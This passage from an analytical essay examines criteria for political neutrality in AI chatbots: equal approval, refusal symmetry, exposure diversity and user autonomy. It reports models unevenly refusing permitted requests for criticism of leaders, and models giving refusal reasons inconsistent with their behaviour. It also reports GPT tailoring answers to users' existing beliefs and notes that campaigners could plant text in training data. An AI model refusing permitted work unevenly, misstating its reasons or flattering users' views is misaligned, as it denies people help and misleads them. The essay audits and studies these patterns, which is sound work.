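Equal approval is a good sign of equal treatment only if the two groups are equally easy to please. If Ben's side distrusts AI and marks every reply in the invented table down by 0.10, the reply that gives both cases equal space scores 0.69 and 0.57. The reply that gives Ben's case more space scores 0.61 with both sides, so it wins, and Ben's side gets a more favourable reply because it is harder to please.

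In PARETO, conservatives and liberals seem to have been about equally generous. Conservatives gave their own side's responses 0.74 and the other side's 0.47, while liberals gave 0.75 and 0.48. This is fairly good evidence against a large difference in generosity among the participants. But they were volunteers on Prolific, a paid survey site, and the researchers had to raise the fee from $2.25 to $3.00 to recruit enough conservatives. Conservatives who didn't take part may trust AI less than those who did.

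Trust can also change while the text stays the same. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Some first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. The conversation then did 28% less to correct their misconception, and they trusted the AI less. PARETO avoided this problem by hiding the models' names, but a developer surveying its own customers could not, so a politician could move the point of equal approval by attacking the company.

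### Who draws the line

Measuring approval by opposing groups requires first dividing people into sides. PARETO's question on wages asks whether participants support raising the federal minimum to $15 an hour. A person who wants $12 has to oppose this, which puts them in the same group as people who would abolish the minimum. Supporters of wage subsidies probably end up in that group too. On guns, participants had to choose between stricter controls and broad Second Amendment rights, although some people want both. The appendices contain two versions of the student debt question, one about cancelling $10,000 per borrower and one that names no limit.

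Stray and colleagues chose questions close to those in established polls, which makes it harder to rig the sides. They also suggest that an algorithm could find the sides in survey data. If it divides a population of n people into k sides, it guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people. Stray thinks an evaluator may be able to handle only three to five sides. With five, the threshold is 20% of the population. The wage subsidy supporters in Carla's country, at 5%, would be guaranteed representation only if there were at least 20 sides.

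Under this rule, the evaluator counts people without judging the quality of their arguments. That keeps the evaluator out of the dispute, but it gives campaigners a reason to make a position look popular. Stray warns that someone could plant text in a model's training data for this purpose. Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, adds that people with better access to developers could have too much influence over the defaults.

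### Neutrality for the sake of trust

Stray and colleagues justify the criterion by arguing that neutrality exists so that people on all sides can trust the same source, as the parties to a conflict trust a mediator. They think a society needs some widely trusted models, but not that every model has to be neutral. PARETO participants who approved of a response also tended to say that they trusted the AI and would use it again. But they answered all these questions within minutes of reading a single reply, so their answers are little evidence about trust over months. The participants' trust could also be misplaced.

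The argument from trust is why Stray would include views he finds wrong or even dangerous. Leaving people out of democratic debate may lead them to attack democracy. He also bases equal treatment on people's dignity rather than the merit of their ideas. He and his colleagues make an exception for cases such as incitement to imminent violence.

Critics of formal equality object that treating a strong side and a weak side alike preserves the strong side's advantage. Stray and colleagues answer that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which often helps the weaker side. This doesn't help when the weaker side is the majority, as low-paid workers might be in a poor country. Stray and colleagues also argue that openly favouring one side would drive the other away and defeat the purpose of a shared source, and that people disagree about who has the power. Ana may point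 to the employers' press office and Ben to the unions' influence over the governing party. A developer that wanted to compensate the weaker side would first have to decide which side that was.

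## Refusal symmetry

A chatbot that writes Ana's essay but refuses Ben's request has clearly treated them differently. Equal treatment is harder to define across thousands of requests, some of which the chatbot should refuse. A developer could promise to apply the *same rule* to both sides or to refuse both sides at the *same rate*, but often it can't do both.

### Same rule or same rate

Suppose a developer forbids its chatbot from writing unproven accusations of crime against named organisations. Ana's side and Ben's side each send 1,000 requests about the minimum wage. Ana's side likes to accuse particular employers of stealing wages, so 80 of its requests break the rule. Only 30 of the requests from Ben's side do, mostly ones about unions. A chatbot that applies the rule perfectly will refuse 8% of the requests from Ana's side and 3% of those from Ben's.

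To refuse 8% of both, the chatbot would have to turn down 50 permitted requests from Ben's side and none from Ana's. To refuse 3% of both, it would have to write 50 forbidden accusations for Ana's side and none for Ben's. To refuse 5.5% of both, it would have to turn down 25 permitted requests from Ben's side and write 25 forbidden accusations for Ana's. Whichever rate the developer picks, some requests that are alike under the rule get different treatment because of the side they came from.

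The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. Let b be the share of a side's requests that break the rule, r the chance that the chatbot refuses a forbidden request, and w the chance that it wrongly refuses a permitted one. That side's refusal rate is then b·r + (1 − b)·w. If r and w are the same for both sides, the gap between their refusal rates is

(b₁ − b₂)(r − w).

This is zero only if the two sides break the rule equally often (b₁ = b₂) or if the chatbot is as likely to refuse a permitted request as a forbidden one (r = w). In the second case, its refusals do not depend on whether a request breaks the rule.

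Auditors like refusal rates because they can count refusals without knowing the developer's rules. Paired prompts, such as the ones behind Anthropic's refusal score, also seem to avoid the conflict between applying the same rule to both sides and refusing both at the same rate. Every request has a counterpart on the other side, so if the counterparts are equivalent, requests from both sides break the rule equally often and the same rule produces the same refusal rate. That result depends on how well the auditor has matched the pairs.

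### The comparison with algorithmic fairness

The fairness theorems that Dai and Xiao compared with Rawls's view of neutrality are closer to this case. They came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been labelled high risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

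Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings go together. For any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. In the data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. If PPV is the same for both groups but p differs, FPR and FNR can't both be equal across the groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for risk scores. Three natural fairness conditions can all hold only if the groups reoffend equally often or the tool predicts perfectly.

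These results apply directly to a chatbot that makes mistakes. Suppose it refuses 90% of forbidden requests and about 2% of permitted ones, whichever political side they come from.

| | Ana's side | Ben's side |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests refused | 72 of 80 | 27 of 30 |
| Permitted requests refused | 18 of 920 | 19 of 970 |
| Share of refusals that are mistakes | 20% | 41% |

Although the chatbot is equally accurate with each side, Ben's side could correctly complain that a refusal it receives is twice as likely to be a mistake, and Ana's side that it gets about twice as many refusals.

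The analogy is weaker for the original conflict between applying the same rule and refusing at the same rate. Equal refusal rates correspond to statistical parity, which neither theorem is about. Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to motivate for predicting crime, and Kleinberg and colleagues say it is often neither feasible nor desirable. Perfect accuracy removes the conflict in their theorem but worsens the one over refusal rates, because a chatbot that never makes a mistake has r = 1 and w = 0, which makes the gap in refusal rates as large as it can be for an accurate chatbot. Also, a court can look up whether someone was arrested again, whereas somebody has to judge whether a request breaks a rule.

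### Who wrote the rule

Ana's side may reply that the developer chose a rule it knew her side would break. If the rule covered accusations against companies but not unions, perhaps only 5 requests from Ben's side would break it instead of 30. Patten's neutral treatment had the same gap, as the 200-word essay trick showed.

Social media companies have faced this accusation for years. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) examines 9,000 Twitter accounts that had posted about the 2020 American election. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the accounts that had used a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those that had used a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump accounts had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. Mosleh and his co-authors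 conclude that the difference in suspensions isn't evidence of a biased policy, but they don't rule out bias.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes, a system on X in which users write corrections to misleading posts. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. Even so, 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received helpful notes.

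This is a good answer to the charge that biased judges are applying the rule, but it doesn't explain why the company enforces that rule rather than another. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* (Chang, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) found that liberals shared politicians' statements that a standard classifier rated as more toxic than those conservatives shared. A platform that was strict about toxicity and relaxed about misinformation might therefore sanction liberals more, even though neither rule names a side. Republicans and Democrats also want different rules. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* reports that they differ substantially over what platforms should remove, and that their beliefs about misinformation don't adequately explain the differences.

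Unequal refusal rates are therefore a reason to examine the rule behind them. An auditor can ask what harm the rule is meant to prevent, and whether it also covers the other side's ways of causing that harm. A rule that bans unproven accusations against companies but not unions fails this check, because a false accusation can damage either. Once the developer extends the rule to unions, a remaining gap between refusal rates of 8% and 3% is much less suspicious. The check works less well when the sides disagree about whether something is harmful.

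### Finding a counterpart

An auditor checking whether a chatbot treats like requests alike has to decide which requests are alike. This is the *counterpart problem*. Wording matters even for requests like Ana's and Ben's, which seem easy to match because "raise it" and "don't raise it" are opposite answers to one question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants." The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2% for the others. The paper acknowledges that such terms may not mean quite the same thing, so a different answer isn't always inconsistent.

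Religions are harder to match. Suppose a chatbot will draw a cartoon of Jesus but not one of Muhammad. If an auditor matches the two figures by their importance to their religions, the chatbot has broken symmetry. A second auditor might match requests by how much they offend believers. Christians have painted Jesus for centuries, while many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad, so this auditor would have to compare the Muhammad cartoon with a more insulting cartoon of Jesus. A third might match by the danger to the publisher, citing the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, in which gunmen killed twelve people. The three auditors could reach different verdicts on the same chatbot.

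Refusal symmetry is also hard to test when parties have different records. Suppose courts have convicted nine ministers from one party of taking bribes and none from the other. Two users, one supporting each party, ask for a leaflet calling the opposing party's ministers convicted criminals. The requests are worded identically, but one leaflet would be true and the other libellous. If the auditor instead asks for the strongest accurate criticism of each party, the chatbot can treat both requests equally, though one leaflet will be more damaging.

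In both examples, the right counterpart depends on the rule. Two requests are equivalent under a rule if they are the same in every respect that the rule makes relevant. The two leaflets are counterparts under a rule against all attacks on parties, but not under a rule against false accusations, which makes truth relevant. A developer that publishes its rules therefore tells auditors how to match requests, and anyone can check the result, which makes the same-rule version fairly definite. The remaining question is whether truth, offence or danger ought to matter, and the political sides may disagree about that.

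Leaders seem easier to match, since two candidates for one office are natural counterparts. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion? (2026)* reports that Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused to predict exit poll answers about Kamala Harris but not about Donald Trump. The refusal was worded as avoiding "partisan predictions," and a rule against those would cover both candidates. A defender could point out that pollsters had more data about Trump, who had headed the ticket in two earlier elections, but that is a different reason from the one stated in the refusal.

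### The Oversight Board's study

Leaders of different countries are harder to compare. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared refusals for ten places. The Board is a group of experts that rules on what Meta may remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the study, which included one of Meta's models.

In March 2026 the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Two asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a leader. Two asked the model to justify violence against the authorities or to write a limerick about it. Each kind of request had four targets per place: an office, a named leader, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. With five repetitions, this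 made 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 got a usable response.

Of the ten places, five punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no laws against it or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board wrote in English from an internet address in Australia.

The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about places with permissive governments and 34% of those about places with restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for China alone. The kind of government made no significant difference to refusals of the other requests. Models refused 41% of requests for an opinion in both groups, and over 90% of requests involving violence.

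The averages conceal large differences between models. These are some of the refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
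| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

The Board's targets aren't all good counterparts. For the institution, it used the House of Lords in the UK and the Communist Party in China. The Lords can revise and delay laws, whereas the Communist Party runs the country, so a flyer against the Lords is a much smaller act of opposition than one against the Party. A better pair is King Charles III and King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia, both largely ceremonial monarchs. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against Charles and none of the five against Sihamoni.

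### A breach, or a response to different laws?

The results clearly violate the same-rate version of refusal symmetry. Whether they violate the same-rule version depends on which rule the models were following, but the Board could observe only the models' replies.

One possible rule is never to write protest material about a named leader. Claude Sonnet 4 cited this rule when it refused to write a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, adding that it "applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, so it did not apply the rule consistently. The Board warns, though, that a model's explanation is not a reliable account of why it refused.

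Another possible rule is not to help with speech that is illegal in the country it concerns. A model could apply this equally to every country and still refuse more requests about Thailand than about Chile, just as the chatbot in the first example refused Ana's side more often. The rule is also defensible, since the flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, and a model could reasonably infer that someone would hand the flyer out there and might go to prison for it. The Board stresses that its user was in Australia, and imagines protesters in Brisbane who can't get help with a legal flyer. That is a fair worry about the limericks, but the wording of the flyer request suggests a protest in Bangkok more than one in Brisbane.

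Local law explains only some of the pattern. Gemini 3 Pro cited laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all its reasoning about the Thai and Cambodian kings. Turkey also punishes criticism of Erdoğan, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers against him. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, which has no such enforced law, but only 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. I don't see a single rule about local law that would produce all of these results. The models therefore probably do respond to differences in law, but unevenly.

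A model that consistently defers to local law treats countries alike, but it also adopts any viewpoint bias in their laws. Thailand, for example, forbids insulting the king but not praising him, like the imaginary ordinance that banned only criticism of the mayor. The most direct test would be to request two flyers about the same leader, one praising him and one attacking him, which would also avoid having to match kings with presidents. The Board requested only critical material, so its study doesn't allow this comparison.

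The causes are uncertain too. The Board suggests that models may have absorbed a slant from their training data, that later training may have made them cautious, or that companies may have restricted them deliberately, perhaps to reduce legal risk. Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that carelessness rather than deliberate censorship could explain many of the effects. Some evidence suggests that governments can influence models through the text they publish or suppress. The Associated Press's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which ChatGPT's answer in English was that China is not generally considered a democracy, while its answer in Chinese was that it depends on the definition. However, that effect appeared when the language changed, and the Board used only English.

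The cause of uneven refusals helps determine whom to blame and how to fix the problem, but it matters less for symmetry, since a user who can't get a flyer is in the same position whether or not the company planned it.

### Refusing everyone

Refusal symmetry can't be a sufficient standard, because a developer can satisfy it without helping anyone. A model that refuses every political request passes both versions of the test, since it applies one rule to everybody and refuses each side 100% of the time. Anthropic could have removed the gap for Claude Sonnet 4 by making it refuse 59% of requests about the permissive places as well. That would have hurt people who wanted to criticise Trump without helping those who wanted to criticise Xi Jinping.

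One remedy is to require a low refusal rate as well. Meta said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). If each side sends half the requests, an overall rate below 2% keeps the gap between the sides below four percentage points, though all the refusals could still fall on one side. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that refusals are an important part of a usable model and that he didn't see why Meta would advertise having fewer. His criticism is reasonable if the extra answers include some that a good rule would forbid.

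When refusals are rare, their symmetry is also weak evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance (2026)*, an audit of models before the Swedish election, classified 0.9% of 146,350 outputs as refusals. Any slant that affected many users must have been in the other 99.1%. A model can also omit information from an answer it gives. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About (2025)* calls this soft censorship and measures it separately from refusals.

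Refusal rates miss a slant in how models answered the Oversight Board's opinion requests. Models declined these requests equally often for both kinds of government, but when they answered, they were more likely to say that users should not protest against the restrictive ones. They gave that answer 232 times and mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, so concern for the user's safety may explain much of it. That explanation is less convincing for the two DeepSeek models, which come from a Chinese company and advised against protesting against Chinese authorities whenever they answered that question.

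Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, avoids having to match requests by asking the same question every time and changing only who asks it. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, an invented user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked for the system's view and then pressed twice for a direct answer. A reply that took no position counted as a refusal. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude gave a position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and to almost nobody else. This is a clear asymmetry, but it is hard to say whom it favours, because Claude didn't adjust its position to agree with those users. OpenAI's GPT answered users of every political identity, so its refusals were about as symmetrical as Gemma's, but its answers roughly matched what each user already believed.

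## Exposure diversity

If a chatbot's answers roughly match what each user already believes, as GPT's did in Timoneda's audit, a conservative and a liberal could both use it for years and rarely see an argument from the other side. A developer who wants to prevent that needs a standard for exposure diversity, the range of viewpoints or sources a user sees.

### From broadcasting to chatbots

The idea of exposure diversity comes from media policy. *Deconstructing the diversity principle* (Napoli, 1999) divided media diversity into three components: source diversity (who owns and produces the media), content diversity (what they publish) and exposure diversity (what audiences actually take in). Regulators had mostly worked on source diversity, by limiting how many outlets one company could own, and hoped the other two would follow.

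But people can ignore most of what is available to them. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, tried to account for how many people each outlet could reach. Napoli (2011), in *Diminished, Enduring, and Emergent Diversity Policy Concerns in an Evolving Media Environment*, recounts that a federal appeals court faulted the Commission for neglecting how many people each outlet actually reached. In New York, the Commission's index had given a community college's television station more weight than the New York Times Company's newspaper and radio station combined.

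Search engines and social networks then began choosing items for each user. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018), in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, asked how such software could widen what people see. They found no accepted definition of diverse exposure, and argued that the right measure depends on what the diversity is for. They describe three democratic purposes, which would give Carla different answers about the minimum wage:

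- If diversity serves individual choice, she should know what options exist and be able to ask for more, but she can stop at one view if she likes.
- If it serves public deliberation, the reply should bring opposing arguments into contact, so that she understands people she disagrees with.
- If it serves dissent, the reply should give extra room to positions that the main parties ignore.

Helberger and colleagues acknowledge that the third purpose means giving up neutrality and balance. Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues later proposed metrics for news recommenders based on democratic theories of this kind in *Recommenders with a Mission* (2021), but a developer still has to choose a theory before choosing a metric.

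A chatbot user may read one answer instead of ten headlines. That answer could cite ten newspapers that all favour a higher minimum wage, or take three different positions from a single encyclopedia article, so the number of sources doesn't show how many viewpoints it includes. The public may also have a choice of models with different leanings, which Fisher and colleagues count as a way to approximate neutrality, but a user who only ever opens one model gains little from that choice.

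### Measuring the diversity of an answer

Ecologists use Shannon entropy to measure how diverse the species in a forest are, and an auditor can use it for the views in an answer. If view *i* takes up a share pᵢ of the text, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An answer with one view scores 0, an answer with two equal views scores 1, and an answer with four equal views scores 2.

Suppose Carla could get either of two 600-word answers about the minimum wage. The first has 300 words on the case for a large rise, 150 on a permanent freeze and 150 on replacing the minimum wage with subsidies. The second has 150 words each on a large rise, a small rise, a permanent freeze and a one-year delay.

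If the auditor recognises three views (raise it, keep it for now, subsidise wages instead), the first answer has shares of ½, ¼ and ¼. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The second answer covers only two of the views, with half the text each, and scores 1 bit. Here is what happens if the auditor merges or splits views:

| Views the auditor recognises | First answer | Second answer |
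|---|---|---|
| Two: raise it now, or don't | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three: raise it, keep it for now, subsidise wages | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Five: large rise, small rise, freeze, delay, subsidies | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The answers tie, then the first scores higher, then the second does, although neither text has changed. Splitting a view with share p adds p times the entropy of its parts to the score. Splitting can therefore never lower the score, nor can merging, which reverses a split, raise it. In the second answer, each half of the text splits evenly in two, which adds ½ + ½ = 1 bit.

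This is the *individuation problem*. Counting views requires first deciding which differences between them matter, and political sides may disagree about that. Under the two-way count, a chatbot could replace the section on subsidies with more text supporting a freeze without lowering its score, and supporters of subsidies would reasonably object.

### Counting options without valuing them

Economists and philosophers have met the same problem in trying to measure freedom of choice. An opportunity set is the set of options open to a person, and a value-neutral ranking would say which of two sets offers more freedom without judging how good the options are. In 1990 Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave only one such ranking:

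1. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
2. Having two options offers more freedom than having just one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

If one traveller can go only by train and another only by red car, they are equally free under the first axiom. If each can now also take a blue car, they remain equally free under the third axiom. Repeating such steps makes all sets of the same size equal, and the second axiom makes larger sets better, so sets must be ranked by their number of options. Pattanaik and Xu call this principle "naive." Most people would say that a train and a blue car offer more choice than two cars of different colours. The third axiom fails because it does not account for how similar the new option is to the old one.

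Later economists have proposed rankings that take the similarity between options into account. The philosopher Charles Taylor had objected in 1979 that counting options also ignores their importance. Communist Albania had banned religion, but it had few traffic lights, so it may have restricted fewer everyday acts than Britain did. Taylor thought it absurd to conclude that Albania was freer. Ian Carter replied in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that we can measure how much freedom people have by the physical extent of the actions open to them, and judge separately how valuable those actions are.

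Carter's reply is harder to apply to political views. An auditor can measure the length of a text without judging its worth, but 300 words may contain one view or five, and to count them someone has to decide how similar two statements must be to express the same view.

### Overton pluralism

In political science, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a goal for AI and defines the window for a question as the set of all *reasonable* answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response covers the whole window.

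The "or" in that definition combines two tests of contestedness that often give different results. In the United States, the view that global warming is mostly natural passes the popularity test even though the evidence is against it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window could produce false balance. They allow developers to impose further restrictions and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

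Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let members of the public determine which views are distinct. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. They used 60 questions, 15 of them political ones from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's slant study and 45 on subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant answered three questions in their own words and rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models' responses represented their perspective. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

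An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The *OvertonScore* is the share of viewpoints a model covers, averaged over the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one held by about 61% of participants and the other by about 5%. It therefore scored 2/6 = 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models covered none of the six. The overall results, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, were as follows:

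| Model | All 60 questions | Political questions | Political questions, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
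| Gemma 3 (Google) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

On the full set of questions, only Gemma's score differed significantly from the average. o4-mini did best on the political questions and DeepSeek V3 did worst, but DeepSeek V3 did best on the other 45 questions. Someone who read all eight responses to each question would have seen only 69% of the viewpoints.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also scored three later models on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would have rated them. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19. The same method had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10, so the 0.02 gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 means little.

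A model can seem neutral without covering many views. Among the seven models that also appeared in the slant study, those with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted. The correlation was moderate (0.41) and, with so few models, could easily be due to chance. But the pattern is plausible, because a bland centrist answer may strike nobody as biased and still leave out most people's views.

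### How many views are there?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues use an algorithm rather than their own judgment to identify distinct viewpoints, but its settings still affect how many it finds. The algorithm splits off people whose votes are far enough from everyone else's and merges groups that are close enough to each other. The researchers tried several thresholds and, for each question, kept the combination that separated the groups most cleanly. The number of viewpoints on the political questions ranged from 3 (on trans rights) to 19 (on firing government workers).

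Very few people hold some of these viewpoints. On gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints and Claude covered two, for a score of 0.15, but 82% of the participants held one of those two. About 60 people answered each question, so the 11 viewpoints Claude missed had about 11 holders in total.

There is fairly good evidence that the groups reflect real differences. On average, participants approved of 85% of statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it. But people who approve of about half of what outsiders say have a lot in common with them, so fewer, broader groups would also be defensible.

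The weighted score is less sensitive to the grouping. If the algorithm splits a group in two and the model covers both halves, or neither, the weighted score doesn't change. But it rewards popular views, much as due weight does. A response that gave only the majority view on guns would score 0.61.

Asking a language model to count the views instead may not help, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models tend to overestimate the number. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* avoids counting. It treats people's answers as points in a space, without first sorting them into groups or opinions, and measures how much of that space a model's answers cover. The problem of telling views apart then becomes one of measuring the distance between them, and somebody still has to decide whether a small rise in the minimum wage is closer to a large rise or to a freeze.

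### What chatbots cite

Sources seem easier to count than views because each has a web address. They also matter to many people. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

Kai-Cheng Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. About 9% were to news outlets. The companies' models cited different outlets, but all relied heavily on a small number. The news citations leaned left and seldom included outlets with low credibility. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets significantly affected which answers users preferred, so competition for users may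 do little to diversify sources.

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. A model's training ends well before polling day, so it depends on web pages for current news. Grok relied heavily on the New York Times, which is surprising given its owner's politics, and Claude relied on Wikipedia. Counting web addresses probably understates the range of Claude's sources, because one Wikipedia article can summarise dozens of newspapers.

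Counting sources can also overstate diversity. *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats* (Smith, 2026), an article on a conservative blog, relays an NPR investigation that found ChatGPT citing fake local news sites before the midterms. Nobody had established who ran the network of sites. If one operator ran ten of them, an auditor could count ten sources by web address or one by operator, so sources have an individuation problem too.

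The views a user sees can also depend on the chatbot's memory of her, which most audits ignore. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test by Princeton researchers with 160 ChatGPT users in five states. Each user asked the same election questions from their own account, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. The researchers measured the slant of the answers, not the range of sources, and report that ChatGPT's answers depend on who is asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals her own belief. A user whose political views are in the chatbot's memory may therefore get a narrower answer than someone else who asks the same question.

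### A moving window, long answers and weak sources

The range of acceptable opinion changes over time. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. A chatbot in 1958 that covered only views with at least 5% support would have left out the one that later prevailed. The range also varies by country. Where governments punish dissent, a survey may record only the views people dare to express.

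One reply is to specify whose window the model covers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests letting the set of views vary with the group, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues say their scores apply to a particular context. The claim that a model covers the views of American adults in 2025 can be true even if the model doesn't cover views in Thailand. Specifying the group makes it possible to say whether a model meets the criterion, but it doesn't help the reformer of 1958, who wanted to reach people who didn't yet agree with her. Sorensen's definition might, since it also admits unpopular answers that have some evidence. That definition works better for factual claims than for moral ones, where people disagree about what counts as evidence.

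Covering more views also makes answers longer. Nineteen views on firing government workers, at 50 words each, would take 950 words. Fisher and colleagues warn of cognitive overload and of irrelevant material included only for coverage. Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore always improves as a response adds perspectives, even if the response becomes harder to read or one group likes it less because it includes another group's view. That is true of the formula, but perhaps not of the ratings, since someone who finds her view in the fourteenth paragraph may not feel mostly represented.

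An auditor could make the comparison fairer by counting how many views each model covers in 300 words. This would also remove a possible advantage for models that write more. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that the training that makes a model more helpful also shifts it towards longer responses, which combine what it would previously have said in several separate ones. A chatbot could also name the main positions briefly and offer to explain the others. Whether that counts as exposure depends on whether Carla accepts the offer. If she never does, the chatbot has increased the supply of views without changing which ones she encounters. Napoli drew the same distinction between supply and exposure for broadcasting.

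Low-quality sources can also raise a diversity score. A chatbot that cites five reputable newspapers equally often has a source entropy of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If it adds five fake local sites and cites all ten equally often, the score rises to log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* answers a similar worry about views by pairing coverage with *validity*. If H is the set of views that people hold or consider defensible, and M is the set that the model presents, then

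coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

A response that includes all six views on gun control and four invented ones has perfect coverage but a validity of 0.6. The chatbot with five fake sites would have a validity of 0.5 if the same measure were applied to its sources.

Someone has to decide which sources are acceptable, but it need not be the developer. A panel drawn from both political sides could probably compile a usable list, since Mosleh's Twitter study reached the same result with ratings from politically balanced groups as with ratings from fact-checkers. The list might still lean one way, as the outlets in Yang's study did. If few outlets on the other side met the panel's standard, the developer could make the list more diverse only by lowering that standard.

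## Preserving the user's autonomy

A chatbot that shows Ana more views than she asked for may broaden her outlook, but she could fairly answer that what she reads is her own business. The fourth criterion, preserving the user's autonomy, is supposed to protect that kind of control. Developers and researchers use the phrase for at least four different demands:

1. *Do what the user asks.* Ana wants an essay for a higher minimum wage, so the chatbot writes one and doesn't add a lecture.
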